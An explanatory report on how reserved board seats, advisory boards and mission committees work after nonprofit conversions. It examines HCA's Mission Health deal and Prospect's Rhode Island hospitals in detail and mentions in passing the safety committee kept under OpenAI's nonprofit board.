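# Reserved board seats and mission committees after nonprofit conversions: the hospital record and AI safety committees

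## What are reserved board seats and mission committees, and why do regulators ask for them?

A reserved board seat is a seat on a company's board that an outside group, rather than the shareholders, has the right to fill. A mission committee is responsible for protecting an organisation's original purpose. In the United States, both come up in conversions, when a nonprofit's business or assets pass to a for-profit company. Most of the history comes from hospitals.

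*Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder, 2018), a chapter of a handbook for state attorneys general, describes the usual conversion as the sale of all or a large part of a charity's assets to a for-profit company. The charity is typically a hospital that needs capital or thinks it cannot survive without a larger partner. A conversion can also be a joint venture, in which the charity keeps a share, or a restructuring that brings in no outside buyer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, restructured in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general allowed the plan on conditions, including that a safety committee remain under the nonprofit's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

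### Why a charity's assets keep their purpose

A nonprofit corporation has no owners in the ordinary sense. It cannot issue stock or pay dividends, and it must spend any surplus on its purposes. Some courts go further and treat everything a nonprofit owns, including its operating revenue, as trust property. A Philadelphia court did so in a 1997 case about Roxborough Memorial Hospital. In *Testimony of the Office of Attorney General*, Wertz and Herne (2023) cited that case to Pennsylvania legislators as the basis of their office's power over hospital sales.

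A trust needs somebody who can enforce it. If a grandmother leaves money in trust for two grandchildren, they can sue a trustee who steals it. But a trust for the sick of a whole county benefits thousands of patients a little, and hardly any of them has enough at stake to hire a lawyer. English courts began to enforce charitable trusts in the fifteenth century, and the attorney general gradually became their main guardian. American states adopted this arrangement. In most of them, Carlson and Calder write, only the attorney general has standing to pursue misuse of charitable money, although some courts now also hear suits by trustees and others with a special interest in a trust.

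The directors may still sell the hospital, but the value has to stay in charitable use. Under a doctrine called cy pres ("as near as possible"), the proceeds must serve purposes as close as practicable to the original ones. Money from a hospital sale might pay for health screening, free care or insurance subsidies for similar patients in the same area.

The seller usually can't spend the money that way itself, because it no longer has a hospital and, in most cases, the buyer has made it promise not to compete. So the proceeds go to a successor foundation, a new or existing charity that uses them to make grants. Grantmakers In Health (2021), an association of health funders, counted 303 foundations that began with such deals or gained assets from them, including some deals between two nonprofits. Together they held almost $40 billion in 2018. The median foundation held $54.1 million, but a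 few are very large. The 2019 sale of Mission Health in North Carolina, the subject of *Lessons Learned from HCA's Purchase of Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina* (Hall, 2025), put $1.5 billion into one. Occasionally almost nothing is left to pass on, because the hospital's debts are as large as its price.

Attorneys general insist that the foundation's trustees and managers do not overlap with the buyer's, because the buyer could otherwise steer the money back into its own programmes and recover part of what it paid. The foundation often also inherits the seller's right to enforce the asset purchase agreement, the sale contract that lists the buyer's promises. Grant-makers can therefore end up responsible for holding a hospital company to those promises.

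Cy pres protects the sale proceeds much more than it protects the hospital. The building, staff and wards go to a company that may run them for profit, so anyone who wants the wards to keep serving the town has to get that commitment from the buyer some other way.

### What an attorney general can do about a sale

Modern review of hospital conversions took shape in the 1990s. The Michigan Attorney General's office first used its authority over hospital assets in 1996, according to its *Charitable Asset Sales*, and the National Association of Attorneys General adopted a model conversion act in 1998. By 2016, at least 25 states had statutes or regulations specific to conversions.

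Regulators everywhere ask much the same questions about a conversion. They ask whether the directors informed themselves and looked at alternatives, whether the price matches fair market value, and whether anyone on the selling side has a private reason to favor the deal, such as a job offer from the buyer. Many states also consider the public interest, which essentially means whether patients, especially poor patients, will still be able to get care.

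Regulators' powers differ much more than the questions they ask. In October 2025, 41 states and the District of Columbia had some explicit authority over hospital transactions, according to *State Spotlight* from Georgetown's Center on Health Insurance Reforms. In some, a hospital only has to give notice. California's statute, which the Urban Institute reproduces, requires the attorney general's written consent before a nonprofit hospital sells its assets to a for-profit company. Rhode Island law gives the attorney general and the health department 180 days each to approve a conversion, approve it with conditions or reject it. Nebraska's attorney general can block a nonprofit hospital's sale by administrative decision, whereas Minnesota's has to persuade a judge.

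Pennsylvania is an example of weak oversight. Its attorney general's office has a written protocol that asks for 90 days' notice and a long list of documents, but Wertz and Herne told legislators that the protocol never became law, so the office has to sue any party that declines to cooperate. The office also has to accept a hospital board's decision unless it finds a violation of law.

Allowing for these differences, a regulator who dislikes a sale can object, go to court, or let the sale through on conditions. In states with approval power, an objection blocks the sale unless the parties win on appeal. A regulator who goes to court can try to stop the sale or undo it afterwards. Conditions are usually set in a letter stating that the office has no objection provided that the parties change certain terms. The buyer might have to keep up the hospital's charity care, stay in Medicare and Medicaid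 (the public insurance programmes for the old and the poor) and run an emergency department for a number of years. Carlson and Calder also report occasional terms that let the community buy the hospital back, or share in the profit if the buyer resells it quickly.

Conditions appeal to regulators because hospital boards tend to sell when they expect trouble, and blocking a sale does not supply the missing capital. The weakness of conditions is that they must be enforced after the sale. Before closing, the buyer needs the regulator's acquiescence and will make concessions to get it. Five years later, somebody has to notice that the company has broken a promise and have the right to act. By Georgetown CHIR's count, only nine states combine approval power with oversight after the deal, and only for some types of transaction. An attorney general's general duty to supervise charities is not enough,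 because it does not extend to directing a charity's day-to-day affairs and the new owner is not a charity.

That gap is probably the main reason regulators ask for a standing body inside or beside the converted organisation. People who live in the town, or who are in the room when the company makes decisions, can notice things that a distant state office will not. In the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Proposed asset transfer by Mission Health System, Inc. and related charitable corporations* (2019), for instance, the letter that let the hospital chain HCA buy Mission Health, one condition was that HCA get the consent of a local advisory board and an independent monitor before using certain exceptions to its promises. A less flattering explanation, which fits many of the same facts, is that a board of well-known local people makes a sale easier to defend in public, whether or not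 the board has any power.

### Three kinds of body and the worry behind each

A local advisory board serves one hospital and consists of local people and the owner's appointees. The sale contract or the regulator sets its powers, which need not include any say over the hospital's budget or chief executive. The board is a response to the worry that the new owner will close services. Some kinds of care, such as behavioural health, pay badly, and a company that answers to investors has reason to drop them. Buyers commonly promise to keep a list of services for some years, with exceptions for hard times. The advisory board's role is to hear about a closure early, and sometimes to judge whether an exception applies.

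A community-held seat is a seat on the converted company's own board that an outside community body has the right to fill. Regulators ask for these seats because they worry that a sale may move decisions from a dozen local trustees to a headquarters in another state, far from the patients. A director in such a seat sees the same papers and votes on the same motions as the other directors. But the director has only one vote and owes duties to the company as a whole, which can be hard to reconcile with speaking for a town.

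A mission committee is meant to address a vaguer worry, that the institution will lose its purpose. A hospital could keep every ward open and still slowly change, for example by chasing unpaid bills harder or having less time for patients without insurance. In 2023 more than a hundred physicians around Asheville protested about HCA's running of Mission in a letter, quoted by Hall, which said the changes had "gutted the heart and soul of our community healthcare system". A list of services would not capture that kind of change. A mission committee's task is to keep checking whether the organisation still serves its original purpose. OpenAI's safety committee is of this type, but its subject is the safety of AI models.

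It helps to rate a body's authority on a separate scale from its name, because a "board" may have no vote on anything and a "committee" may have a veto.

### From being told to choosing the directors

Fairhaven is an invented hospital that a national chain bought from a local charity. Three years after the sale, the chain wants to close the maternity ward, which loses money. What a local body can do about this depends on which of five powers it holds, listed here from weakest to strongest.

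1. Being told. The chain must inform the body. The local board receives a letter on Monday: the ward closes on Friday. Its members can ring the newspaper or the attorney general, but the chain does not have to wait for them.
2. Being consulted. The chain must ask for the body's view before it acts. The board holds a hearing, two hundred parents turn up, and the board votes against the closure. The chain thanks everyone and closes the ward.
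3. A consent right, which is a veto over acts that the contract lists. Closing the maternity ward is on the list. The board refuses its approval and the ward stays open.
4. An initiative right, which is the power to make the company do something. The ward has stopped delivering babies because its last two obstetricians left and the chain did not replace them. The board instructs the chain to hire new ones and reopen, and the chain has to comply.
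5. The right to appoint and remove directors. The local body can replace most of the board of the company that owns Fairhaven. It dismisses the directors who favoured closure and picks others who will keep the ward.

The step from a consent right to an initiative right is important because a veto works only when there is a proposal to refuse. In the fourth example, nobody proposed to close anything, so a board with only a veto could not have stopped the ward from emptying. A veto also depends on its trigger, the event that allows the board to use it. If the trigger in the contract is "closing" the ward, the chain might cut it from twelve beds to two and argue that the board has no say.

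The right to appoint and remove directors comes last because it does not require listing the protected decisions in advance. The directors who keep the maternity ward open will also decide about the emergency department next year, whatever the contract says about emergency departments. But this right is blunt and slow to use, and a body unwilling to dismiss a whole board might do better with a well-drafted veto, so the ranking is rough.

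An outside community group that appoints one director out of eleven can lose every vote ten to one, so its seat gives it something close to consultation, with better information. The seat becomes a consent right if the company's rules require that director's agreement for certain acts. Only a group that chooses, and can remove, a majority of the board has the fifth and strongest power. The OpenAI nonprofit has this power over the new for-profit company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

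### When a body has real authority

The test for the hospital cases and for OpenAI's committee is whether the body could change a decision that the owner wanted to make. A right to be informed or consulted does not meet this test. An advisory board may persuade a hospital chain to keep a ward open, which is valuable, but it has authority only if it can prevent the closure when the chain still wants it.

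The test is what a body could have done, which is harder to observe than what it did. Suppose a board with a veto approves every request for ten years. The requests may all have been reasonable, or the company may never have sent the ones it expected to lose, in which case the veto was working. The members may also have been friends of the management, or may have learned of each closure after the staff had gone. The minutes would look the same in all of these cases. The informative cases are those in which the owner wanted something that the body, or the people it was there to represent, plainly did not want. For each one, we need to know what the contract allowed the body to do, whether it was told in time to act, and who could have gone to court if the owner had gone ahead anyway.

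## What could the local boards at HCA's Mission hospitals block, and what did they do?

Mission Health was a nonprofit hospital system in the mountains of western North Carolina. It had the 815-bed Mission Hospital in Asheville, with the region's only Level II trauma centre, and five hospitals of 25 to 30 beds in the small towns around it. The system was financially sound, but its directors doubted that it could stay independent for long, and in 2018 they agreed to sell it to HCA Healthcare, the world's largest for-profit hospital chain. Hall's Wake Forest University study of the sale, which drew on interviews with 50 people, found that many directors had expected HCA to save money on purchasing and administration. They do not seem to have expected deep cuts in the staff who look after patients.

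The sale contract protects services and buildings and gives local boards a veto over closing them. HCA has kept the hospitals open and, at least until mid-2024, never asked a board to let it end a protected service. The complaints that followed were about too few nurses, long waits in the emergency department and cancer doctors leaving, and the boards had no clear power over any of these.

### Who sat on the boards, and what they could refuse

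Under the contract, Mission Hospital has an Advisory Board and each of the five small hospitals has a Local Advisory Board. Each board has eight seats. HCA fills four and may choose its own employees. Dogwood Health Trust, the successor foundation, fills the other four. Each side also picks the replacements for its own members. HCA names the members in its annual compliance report. Affiliated Monitors, the firm that now checks HCA's reports, does not name them in its *Monitoring Report for Fifth Annual Compliance Review Cycle* (2024), although it spoke to three of Dogwood's four appointees at Mission Hospital.

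A board can approve something only if a majority of each half votes for it, which takes three votes when all four members of a half are present. Suppose HCA wants to end a service at one of the small hospitals and its own four appointees vote yes. If two of the four Dogwood appointees vote no or abstain, the request fails, even though six of the eight members supported it. Dogwood's half can therefore veto anything that comes to a vote.

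The rule also prevents Dogwood's half of a board from passing anything without HCA's half. The effect is limited because the contract gives the boards very little to pass. HCA needs a board's consent to end a listed service, sell or close a hospital, take a hospital out of Medicare and Medicaid, weaken the charity-care policy or drop the Mission Health name. A board can release HCA from these promises but cannot add new ones, and if it takes no action, the promises stay in place.

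These rights let the advisory boards give or withhold consent, but not initiate action. The boards also cannot sue HCA, because that right belongs to Dogwood and, in some circumstances, the attorney general. Each hospital also has an ordinary board of directors, which handles matters such as recruiting doctors and checking their credentials. The advisory boards have no role in that work or in setting budgets or staffing.

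Most of the promises run for ten years, until January 2029. After that, as the state reads the contract, HCA must keep the listed services at Mission Hospital unless a "contingency" arises, such as a shortage of qualified doctors or a large fall in patient numbers. The Advisory Board is responsible for settling disputes over whether a contingency has occurred, but it can act only if a majority of HCA's appointees agree, so it is unlikely to rule against HCA.

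### What the attorney general changed before the sale closed

HCA, Mission and Dogwood made their first contract in August 2018 and replaced it with a revised one on 31 January 2019, after the office of Josh Stein, then North Carolina's attorney general, negotiated changes. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Key terms before and after Attorney General's Office negotiations* shows the old and new wording side by side.

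| Subject | First contract | Revised contract |
|---|---|---|
| How long HCA must keep listed services at the five small hospitals | Five years | Ten years |
| Who must agree before HCA ends one of those services or closes one of those hospitals | The Local Advisory Board | The Local Advisory Board and an independent monitor |
| What the list of services contains | Bare names, such as "Surgical Services" | Definitions, including twelve required capabilities for obstetrics at the McDowell hospital |
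| When HCA can plead force majeure (events beyond its control) after government action or an economic downturn | When the event makes a service "commercially unreasonable" | Only after at least 24 months of material losses that HCA had not expected; for a downturn, a declared national recession and 36 months of losses |
| Who must approve a weaker charity-care policy | The relevant board | The relevant board and the monitor |
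| Who can enforce the main promises | Mission, then Dogwood | Dogwood, or the attorney general if Dogwood fails to act within 40 days of a warning |

Requiring the monitor's consent is probably the most useful of these changes. A small-town board might accept a closure that HCA presented as unavoidable. The monitor's team should be better able to judge that claim, because it must include someone with at least twelve years in hospital management who has never worked for HCA or Mission. Dogwood chooses and pays the monitor, but HCA must agree to the choice, which gives the company a veto over who checks its compliance.

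HCA can end a service at Mission Hospital itself without the monitor's signature if the Advisory Board consents in writing. This gap is surprising because Mission Hospital provides almost 90 percent of hospital care for people in Buncombe and Madison counties, and the cuts that led to the lawsuit happened there.

Some of the new definitions also help HCA. The McDowell hospital must keep a 24-hour emergency service at least as good as the one it had when the sale closed, but at the other four small hospitals, "emergency services" means that staff can start life-saving measures at any hour "at a first-aid level of response" and have arrangements for sending patients elsewhere. For surgery and general inpatient care, HCA sets the level of service "in its reasonable discretion", judged partly by how it runs its other hospitals of the same kind. A much smaller service could meet these definitions,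 and no board would get a vote. Between the fifth and tenth years, HCA may also end a listed service at a small hospital after a "quality or safety occurrence".

Stein's office also moved legal disputes over the main promises from private arbitration to the North Carolina Business Court. It tried to keep Dogwood independent, because Dogwood would appoint half of every local board and hold the right to sue. The North Carolina Department of Justice barred HCA's employees and anyone with a material business relationship with HCA from Dogwood's own board. Members of Mission's old board could not join it immediately after the sale. Dogwood also had to include six outsiders from across the region on its committees, including the one that checks whether HCA keeps its promises.

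### What the boards did with their powers

The minutes for 2023 show one meeting for each board. The Advisory Board at Mission Hospital met for 43 minutes. (The minutes date this meeting to June, but HCA's annual report dates it to August.) The five local boards each met for between 15 and 45 minutes, bringing the total for all six boards to 167 minutes. The only business Affiliated Monitors reports is that the boards received and approved HCA's annual report and its report on capital spending.

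As of July 2024, when that review came out, HCA had not asked any board for permission to end a protected service, so no board had voted on such a request. HCA also had not sold or closed a hospital during the year under review. The review records no waiver of any other promise, and no later request is known.

Dogwood's four appointees and the monitor may have deterred HCA from proposing closures, or HCA may never have wanted to close anything. HCA had stated in the contract that it did not intend to close a hospital or end a service within ten years. Hall calls it "purely speculative" whether the contract will bring the small hospitals more support than they would have had without it. Services at those hospitals did shrink in places, but Affiliated Monitors attributed this mainly to individual doctors leaving and being hard to replace, and in 2023 it saw no sign of a deliberate plan.

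The monitor concluded in only one case that HCA should have asked the boards for approval and did not. The charity-care policy that HCA inherited from the sale barred it from placing a lien (a creditor's claim on a debtor's home) on a property worth less than $300,000. A new version of the policy, in effect from 1 March 2023, omitted this limit. When the six boards met that summer, nobody had asked them to approve the change.

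HCA's annual report for 2023 said that the policy had not changed. When the monitor asked for a copy of the current text, the president of HCA's North Carolina division insisted on 19 June 2024 that there had been no revision. Two days later HCA's designated contact wrote that there had been one, and the company then corrected its report. The contract lets HCA revise the policy without approval if patients end up with no less access to care. HCA argued that it never places liens on patients' homes, whatever they are worth, so the deleted sentence was redundant and removing it did patients no harm. Affiliated Monitors accepted that HCA had acted in good faith but concluded that the change needed the consent of both the boards and the monitor, because without the limit nothing in the policy would stop HCA from placing liens on homes of any value if it resumed the practice.

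HCA had revised the policy once before, in October 2020, also without a vote. The monitor then, Gibbins Advisors, agreed that no vote was necessary, and HCA's report for that year did not mention the revision. Dogwood adopted the newer finding. *Monitor finds noncompliance issues at HCA Mission Hospital* (Becker's Hospital Review) lists the failure to seek approval among three potential breaches in a letter from the foundation. By July 2025 two of the three had been resolved, leaving the one about emergency and cancer care, according to *Latest HCA oversight report highlights outstanding Mission ER, oncology care issues* (Public Radio East, 2025).

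Other changes reduced charity care more than the deleted sentence did. Hall found that fewer poor patients received free treatment after the sale. HCA usually asked eligible patients for a substantial deposit before treating them, made approval harder to get, and applied the policy only to care too urgent to postpone. Before the sale, Mission's old board had chosen HCA's standard policy over its own because it believed HCA's was somewhat more generous. The local boards could vote on revisions to the written policy, but such votes are a poor way to catch changes in a billing office's practices.

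Dogwood, as a party to the contract, can also agree to change it. The parties have amended it twice, and by the monitor's description neither amendment changed the clauses that the boards guard. The June 2020 amendment allowed formal notices by email for a few months. The other, effective in April 2022, replaced a $25 million investment fund that HCA had promised with a different fund, and the monitor treats HCA's promise as permanently met.

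Other protections expired. HCA had to keep its community programmes, such as medication help for uninsured patients, for one year, after which it could end one by giving Dogwood 90 days' notice. It also had to keep long-term acute care, for patients who need weeks of hospital treatment, on the St. Joseph's campus in Asheville for two years, until 31 January 2021. The contract therefore allowed the later closure of Asheville Specialty Hospital, which provided this care, and the boards had no say in it.

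The clearest test of the veto may be a small one, the end of industrial rehabilitation at CarePartners, Mission's rehabilitation and home-care arm. WHQR's *Judge allows NC attorney general's lawsuit against HCA over Mission Hospital to proceed* (2026) describes the monitor's July 2026 report that the service had stopped. The contract's list covers services at CarePartners. If industrial rehabilitation is on that list, HCA needed the Advisory Board's written consent, and the monitor's finding suggests that HCA did not have it. The monitor found only a "potential" violation, however, and 828newsNOW reports that Dogwood and the monitor took care to explain that word to reporters.

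### Were the staffing cuts something the Advisory Board could veto?

Mission's operating margin had been 2 to 4 percent before the sale. After the first year of the pandemic its profits rose to more than $100 million a year, several times the old level. Hall compared Mission with eleven similar hospitals and traced most of the gain to lower spending on patient care. Mission had employed more patient-care staff for its workload than the average of that group, and under HCA it fell to the bottom. (The foundation that paid for Hall's study also supports a law firm that is suing HCA over antitrust issues. Hall says that it had no influence on the work.)

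The North Carolina Attorney General's *Complaint*, filed in December 2023, describes the effects of the cuts inside the hospital. A new tower raised the emergency department from 68 beds to 94 in October 2019, but HCA then often closed a whole section of 12 to 24 beds because it had not staffed them. Close to 100 ward beds were out of use for the same reason, so patients who needed one waited in the emergency department and took up space there. Patients spent an average of 236 minutes in the department, compared with 175 across the state. The number of patients brought in by Buncombe County's ambulances who waited more than an hour for a bed rose from four in all of 2018 to 104 between April and June 2023.

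These are a plaintiff's claims, and no court has ruled on them. But HCA did not contest the separate findings of state inspectors, who concluded in December 2023 that conditions in the emergency department put patients in "immediate jeopardy", the most serious finding American hospital regulators can make.

HCA may not "discontinue the provision" of the listed services without the Advisory Board's consent, and the list includes emergency and trauma care "generally consistent with the current Level II Trauma Program". HCA never proposed to stop providing emergency care, but it left beds unstaffed, shift by shift. On its reading of the contract, this did not require the board's consent. The attorney general argues that a trauma programme at this level has to meet state standards, such as no more than two intensive-care patients to a nurse. Mission's nurses often had three or four, so in his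 view HCA had already discontinued the service it had promised.

Cancer care is a closer case. Staffed inpatient cancer beds fell from 44 to 24, which raises the same question as the emergency beds. The five medical oncologists whom Mission employed in 2021 had all left by November 2023. Their departures involved no decision to veto, because they resigned, as the obstetricians did at the invented Fairhaven hospital. The attorney general says the oncologists left because HCA denied them enough nurses and office staff.

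In September 2023, Messino Cancer Centers, an independent medical group whose doctors treated patients at Mission, announced that it would stop giving chemotherapy for acute leukaemia there. Patients now had to travel to Charlotte or the Raleigh area. Chemotherapy is on the contract's list, so the board would have had a strong claim to a vote if HCA had made the announcement instead of Messino. HCA says that Messino's doctors chose to end their agreement with Mission and work with another cancer network, and that HCA has no control over them. The attorney general says that HCA forced the service to end by supplying too few nurses and drugs and employing only one pharmacist trained to prepare the treatment.

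In practice HCA decided whether the board could use its power, since nothing reached the board unless the company thought it was discontinuing a service. In its annual report for 2023, HCA said that it had not discontinued any listed service at Mission Hospital. Dogwood's appointees had another source in the monitor, which is supposed to advise them about HCA's compliance, but the monitor also depended on HCA for information. In 2024 HCA took from March to late May to answer Affiliated Monitors' first request for information and arranged only one of the staff interviews the firm had asked for. Clifford (2026) reports that during a later review Mission withheld some records as privileged or proprietary and, according to the monitor, "just declined" to produce others. HCA's spokeswoman said that the hospital had provided everything requested.

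Affiliated Monitors found HCA in potential breach over emergency and cancer care in 2023 and left the final decision to the court. The pressure on HCA appears to have come from outside the boards. Elected officials, the Asheville doctors and more than 60 clergy complained in public letters, and two counties suspended normal ambulance transport to Mission for a time. In February 2024 federal officials gave Mission 23 days to fix the emergency department or lose Medicare funding, and they accepted the plan HCA produced. Hall saw early signs of improvement and attributed them to the Medicare threat and the lawsuit, but the improvement may not have lasted. Federal regulators made further findings of immediate jeopardy at Mission in 2025 and January 2026, though they eventually lifted them all.

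### North Carolina v. HCA

Stein sued "on behalf of and in the name of Dogwood", the route his office had negotiated in 2019 for cases where the foundation does not enforce the contract itself. Dogwood had hired the monitors and passed their findings to the attorney general, but had not taken HCA to court. According to Mountain Xpress, the foundation acknowledged in 2024 that the attorney general and local people had asked it to be more open about how it oversees HCA. The state wants the court to declare that HCA broke the contract and permanently order it to comply.

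The case depends largely on the words "shall not discontinue". The state says that HCA must provide the listed services at substantially the same level as Mission did before the sale. HCA says that it would break the promise only by eliminating a service completely. It also counterclaimed, asking the court to rule that it need only offer facilities and equipment for any doctor on Mission's staff to use. HCA says that it never agreed to employ a given number of doctors, and the text contains no such promise.

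The answer will also settle what the Advisory Board's veto covered. If HCA is right, it could have cut the cancer unit from 44 beds to one without asking anybody. The state argues that HCA needed the board's written consent for any deep cut in a listed service. If so, four local people have held a veto over much of Mission's downsizing since 2019 but were never asked to use it.

HCA told reporters that it meets or exceeds its commitments, according to Mountain Xpress' *HCA hands itself a clean bill of health for Mission sale agreement*. It built the promised 120-bed behavioural health hospital and a replacement for one of the small hospitals, and spent $232 million on other capital projects. Hall credits the company with getting supplies to Mission quickly during the pandemic and after Hurricane Helene in 2024. He also found that Mission's scores from the main hospital rating agencies did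 not collapse, except those for patient experience, although he suspects that reporting practices inflated some scores.

In July 2026 Judge Julianna Theall Earp of the Business Court refused to decide the case without a trial. She found both sides' readings of "shall not discontinue" reasonable and the evidence of what the parties had intended inconsistent, WHQR reported. She also held that HCA must "take all steps necessary to actually provide" emergency and cancer services, according to *AG Jackson Wins Key Arguments as HCA/Mission Hospital Case Proceeds to Trial* (2026), from the North Carolina Department of Justice, now led by Attorney General Jeff Jackson. If so, offering rooms and equipment is not enough, and the remaining question is how far a service can shrink before HCA has discontinued it. Earp retired days later, and the case passed to Judge Mark A. Davis.

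In October HCA also argued that the attorney general has no power to enforce a deal between two private parties (Fowler, 2026, *Hospital Operator Challenges NC AG's Power Over Merger*). State senator Julie Mayfield called this "grasping at straws" (North Carolina Health News, 2026, *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority to enforce purchase*). The argument seems unlikely to succeed, because HCA signed a contract that gives the attorney general the right to enforce these promises when Dogwood does not. If it did succeed, Dogwood would probably be the only body left that could sue over them.

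Jackson's office defended its power to sue in a filing that Price (2026) reported on 23 November 2026 in *NC AG Defends Suit Over Alleged Hospital Quality Shortfalls*. The case had not gone to trial by then, almost three years after Stein filed the complaint. HCA's ten-year promise to keep the services going has a little over two years left.

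## What happened in Rhode Island, where a community body held seats on the owner's board?

The advisory boards at Mission's hospitals sat outside HCA's own management, but in Rhode Island a community body had seats on the board of the company that owned the hospitals. In June 2014 Prospect Medical Holdings, a for-profit hospital company based in Los Angeles, bought two hospitals in and near Providence from a local nonprofit. The nonprofit kept 15 percent of the new joint company and appointed four of its eight directors. By March 2019 the nonprofit was suing to see the company's accounts.

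The hospitals were Roger Williams Medical Center, with 220 beds, and Our Lady of Fatima, with 278. The nonprofit, then called CharterCARE Health Partners, later became CharterCARE Community Board. The joint company was Prospect CharterCARE. The Rhode Island attorney general's decision of May 2014, which approved the sale, describes its structure. Wistow, Sheehan and colleagues (2020) attached that decision to a court filing against Prospect, *Plan Receiver and Liquidating Receiver's Memorandum in Support of Their Motion*. They were lawyers in the case, so their account of how Prospect behaved is one side's argument.

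### Why the nonprofit wanted half the board

The idea for the seats came from the nonprofit seller. The two hospitals had merged under one parent in 2009, when together they were losing more than $8 million a year. The merger cut the operating loss to about $3 million, but pension costs pushed the 2012 loss back above $8 million, and the buildings needed work. In December 2011 the nonprofit asked 22 organisations for proposals. Its criteria included a structure that let its board keep taking part in governance, "preferably a joint venture structure". Six replied, and in March 2013 the nonprofit chose Prospect.

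The nonprofit considered local governance when it judged the price. It never commissioned an appraisal of the whole deal, explaining to the state that any valuation would have to be measured against its requirement for local ownership and governance. The attorney general's accountant then found the price fair, relying partly on the criteria the nonprofit's board had set. In effect, the nonprofit accepted the seats as part of what it received for its hospitals.

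Prospect paid $45 million in cash. About $31 million of it paid off the hospitals' bonds and $14 million went into the pension plan for Fatima's employees, which left no proceeds for a successor foundation. CharterCARE Community Board began with a minority stake, compared with Dogwood's $1.5 billion, and its old hospital corporations still had debts to settle. Prospect also promised to invest $50 million in the hospitals over four years, on top of at least $10 million a year of routine investment.

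Attorney General Peter Kilmartin approved the sale with 30 conditions. He wrote that the equal board would let the nonprofit keep "a significant degree of control", though courts have their own tests for when seats in a joint venture amount to control. Almost all of the 28 people who spoke at a public meeting that April supported the sale.

### What the board decided and what Prospect decided

Prospect held 85 percent of the joint company and the nonprofit held 15 percent. The Prospect Entities' *Proof of Claim*, a later court filing by the buyer's companies, confirms this split. Each owner appointed four directors and could remove them at any time. At least one of the nonprofit's four had to be a physician. If the nonprofit failed to meet a call for more capital and its stake fell to 5 percent, it would lose one seat.

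The company's operating agreement required board approval for decisions including changes to the company's mission, the strategic plan, the yearly operating and capital budgets, the charity-care policy, cuts to essential services at either hospital, mergers and dissolution. Kilmartin describes the voting rule only briefly, but it seems that a proposal needed a majority of each owner's directors, as on Mission's advisory boards. If so, the nonprofit's directors could veto any of these decisions, and would probably have kept that power even with one fewer seat.

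This list was much better than the one at Mission. It covered budgets, which HCA's advisory boards never saw, and the "reduction" of essential services, whereas HCA's contract said only "discontinue". Under these terms, a deep cut to a cancer unit would probably have needed a vote.

Prospect ran the hospitals from day to day. The joint company's managing member, a Prospect subsidiary, passed the work to another Prospect subsidiary, Prospect East Hospital Advisory Services, for a monthly fee of 2 percent of net revenue. The management contract, later published as *Prospect RI Management Services Agreement* (2020), gave Advisory Services authority over "the business, operations and assets" but preserved the board's "ultimate authority" in another clause. If the contract conflicted with the operating agreement, the operating agreement would prevail.

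| Decision | Who made it | Could the nonprofit's directors stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting essential services at Roger Williams or Fatima | The joint company's board | Yes |
| The yearly budgets | The joint company's board | Yes |
| Running the hospitals day to day | Prospect's manager | No, unless the matter was on the board's list |
| Each instalment of the promised $50 million | The board asked for it, and both owners had to accept the supporting analysis | Yes, but they could not demand money without Prospect's directors |
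| Dividends and borrowing by Prospect Medical Holdings | The parent company | No |

Any three directors could call a special meeting, so the nonprofit's four could always get a subject discussed. But they had no initiative right, so they could not pass a motion to hire nurses or repair a roof without support from Prospect's directors. If the two halves of the board disagreed, Prospect's manager kept running the hospitals.

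The manager was also better informed than the board. The hospitals' executives reported to both the board and Prospect's executives, and the manager supervised them daily. The board had to meet only four times a year, once in person. Each hospital also had a local board, half of it doctors from the hospital's staff, which checked doctors' credentials and advised the main board on plans and local concerns but had no veto.

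One of Kilmartin's conditions probably made it harder for the nonprofit to learn what was going on at the company. To keep the nonprofit independent of the buyer, he barred anyone from being a director or officer of both. The four people the nonprofit sent to the company's board therefore could not sit on the nonprofit's own board. The rule makes sense where a foundation holds money that the buyer would like to have. Here it meant that the people who saw the company's papers owed duties to the company and were not the ones who had to decide what to do with the nonprofit's stake.

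### CharterCARE Community Board v. Samuel Lee

The operating agreement gave the nonprofit a put option, which let it require Prospect to buy its 15 percent stake at a price set with the help of appraisers. The option was open for 90 days, starting around the fifth anniversary of the sale. To decide whether to use it, the nonprofit needed to know what the stake was worth, which depended partly on whether Prospect had put in the $50 million.

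The four-year period for the $50 million ended in June 2018. That September the nonprofit began writing to Prospect's companies for information. It said they refused its requests, wholly or in part, and it sued on 11 March 2019. The case is named after Samuel Lee, Prospect's chief executive. The Prospect Entities responded by asking permission to sue the nonprofit in Delaware for breach of the same operating agreement.

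A consent order in April 2019 settled the immediate dispute. The joint company agreed to hand over financial information by mid-May and to answer reasonable further requests within 15 days, and the parties extended the option period to the end of the year. They later extended it twice more. In January 2020 the nonprofit's side sent 20 questions and asked for ten categories of documents. The company objected that it had already done what the order required, and that the nonprofit now wanted enough material for a full appraisal, which the agreement allowed only after the nonprofit exercised the option.

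On 21 July 2020 Judge Stern of the Rhode Island Superior Court ruled on eleven categories of documents. He granted five in full and two in part, postponed a decision on two, and refused two. He agreed with the company that the nonprofit could not use the consent order to skip the formal process, so the nonprofit could not have the company's earlier valuations. But he ordered the company to produce its financial statements, records of the long-term investment, the analyses behind that investment, and any evidence that the nonprofit had received notice of them and found them acceptable.

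Judge Stern also ordered the company to open its books. The operating agreement gave the nonprofit full access to them, and the company had not disputed this. Even with half the board and a consent order, the nonprofit still needed a judge to enforce that right. Its board seats gave him nothing to enforce, so he relied on the consent order and on the access clause, which was the nonprofit's right as a part-owner of the company.

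By then court-appointed receivers had taken over the nonprofit's side of the case, and the rest of this paragraph is their account. At 8:37 on a Friday evening, less than four hours before the deadline, the company sent 2,428 pages. Most of the pages about investment were invoices and requisitions, out of order, and the lawyers' staff spent nearly 40 hours sorting them. At least 994 pages were copies of papers the receivers already had from the attorney general. The receivers asked when their expert could inspect the books and got no reply.

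Wistow and colleagues focused mostly on what the delivery lacked. Under the operating agreement, the board was to decide when Prospect should pay in each part of the $50 million. Each request needed a return-on-investment calculation or an assessment of need that both owners accepted. The delivery contained no calculations or assessments, no notice to the nonprofit and no sign of its acceptance. The receivers concluded that no such documents existed, and in October 2020 they asked the judge to treat as established that Prospect had made none of the promised contributions.

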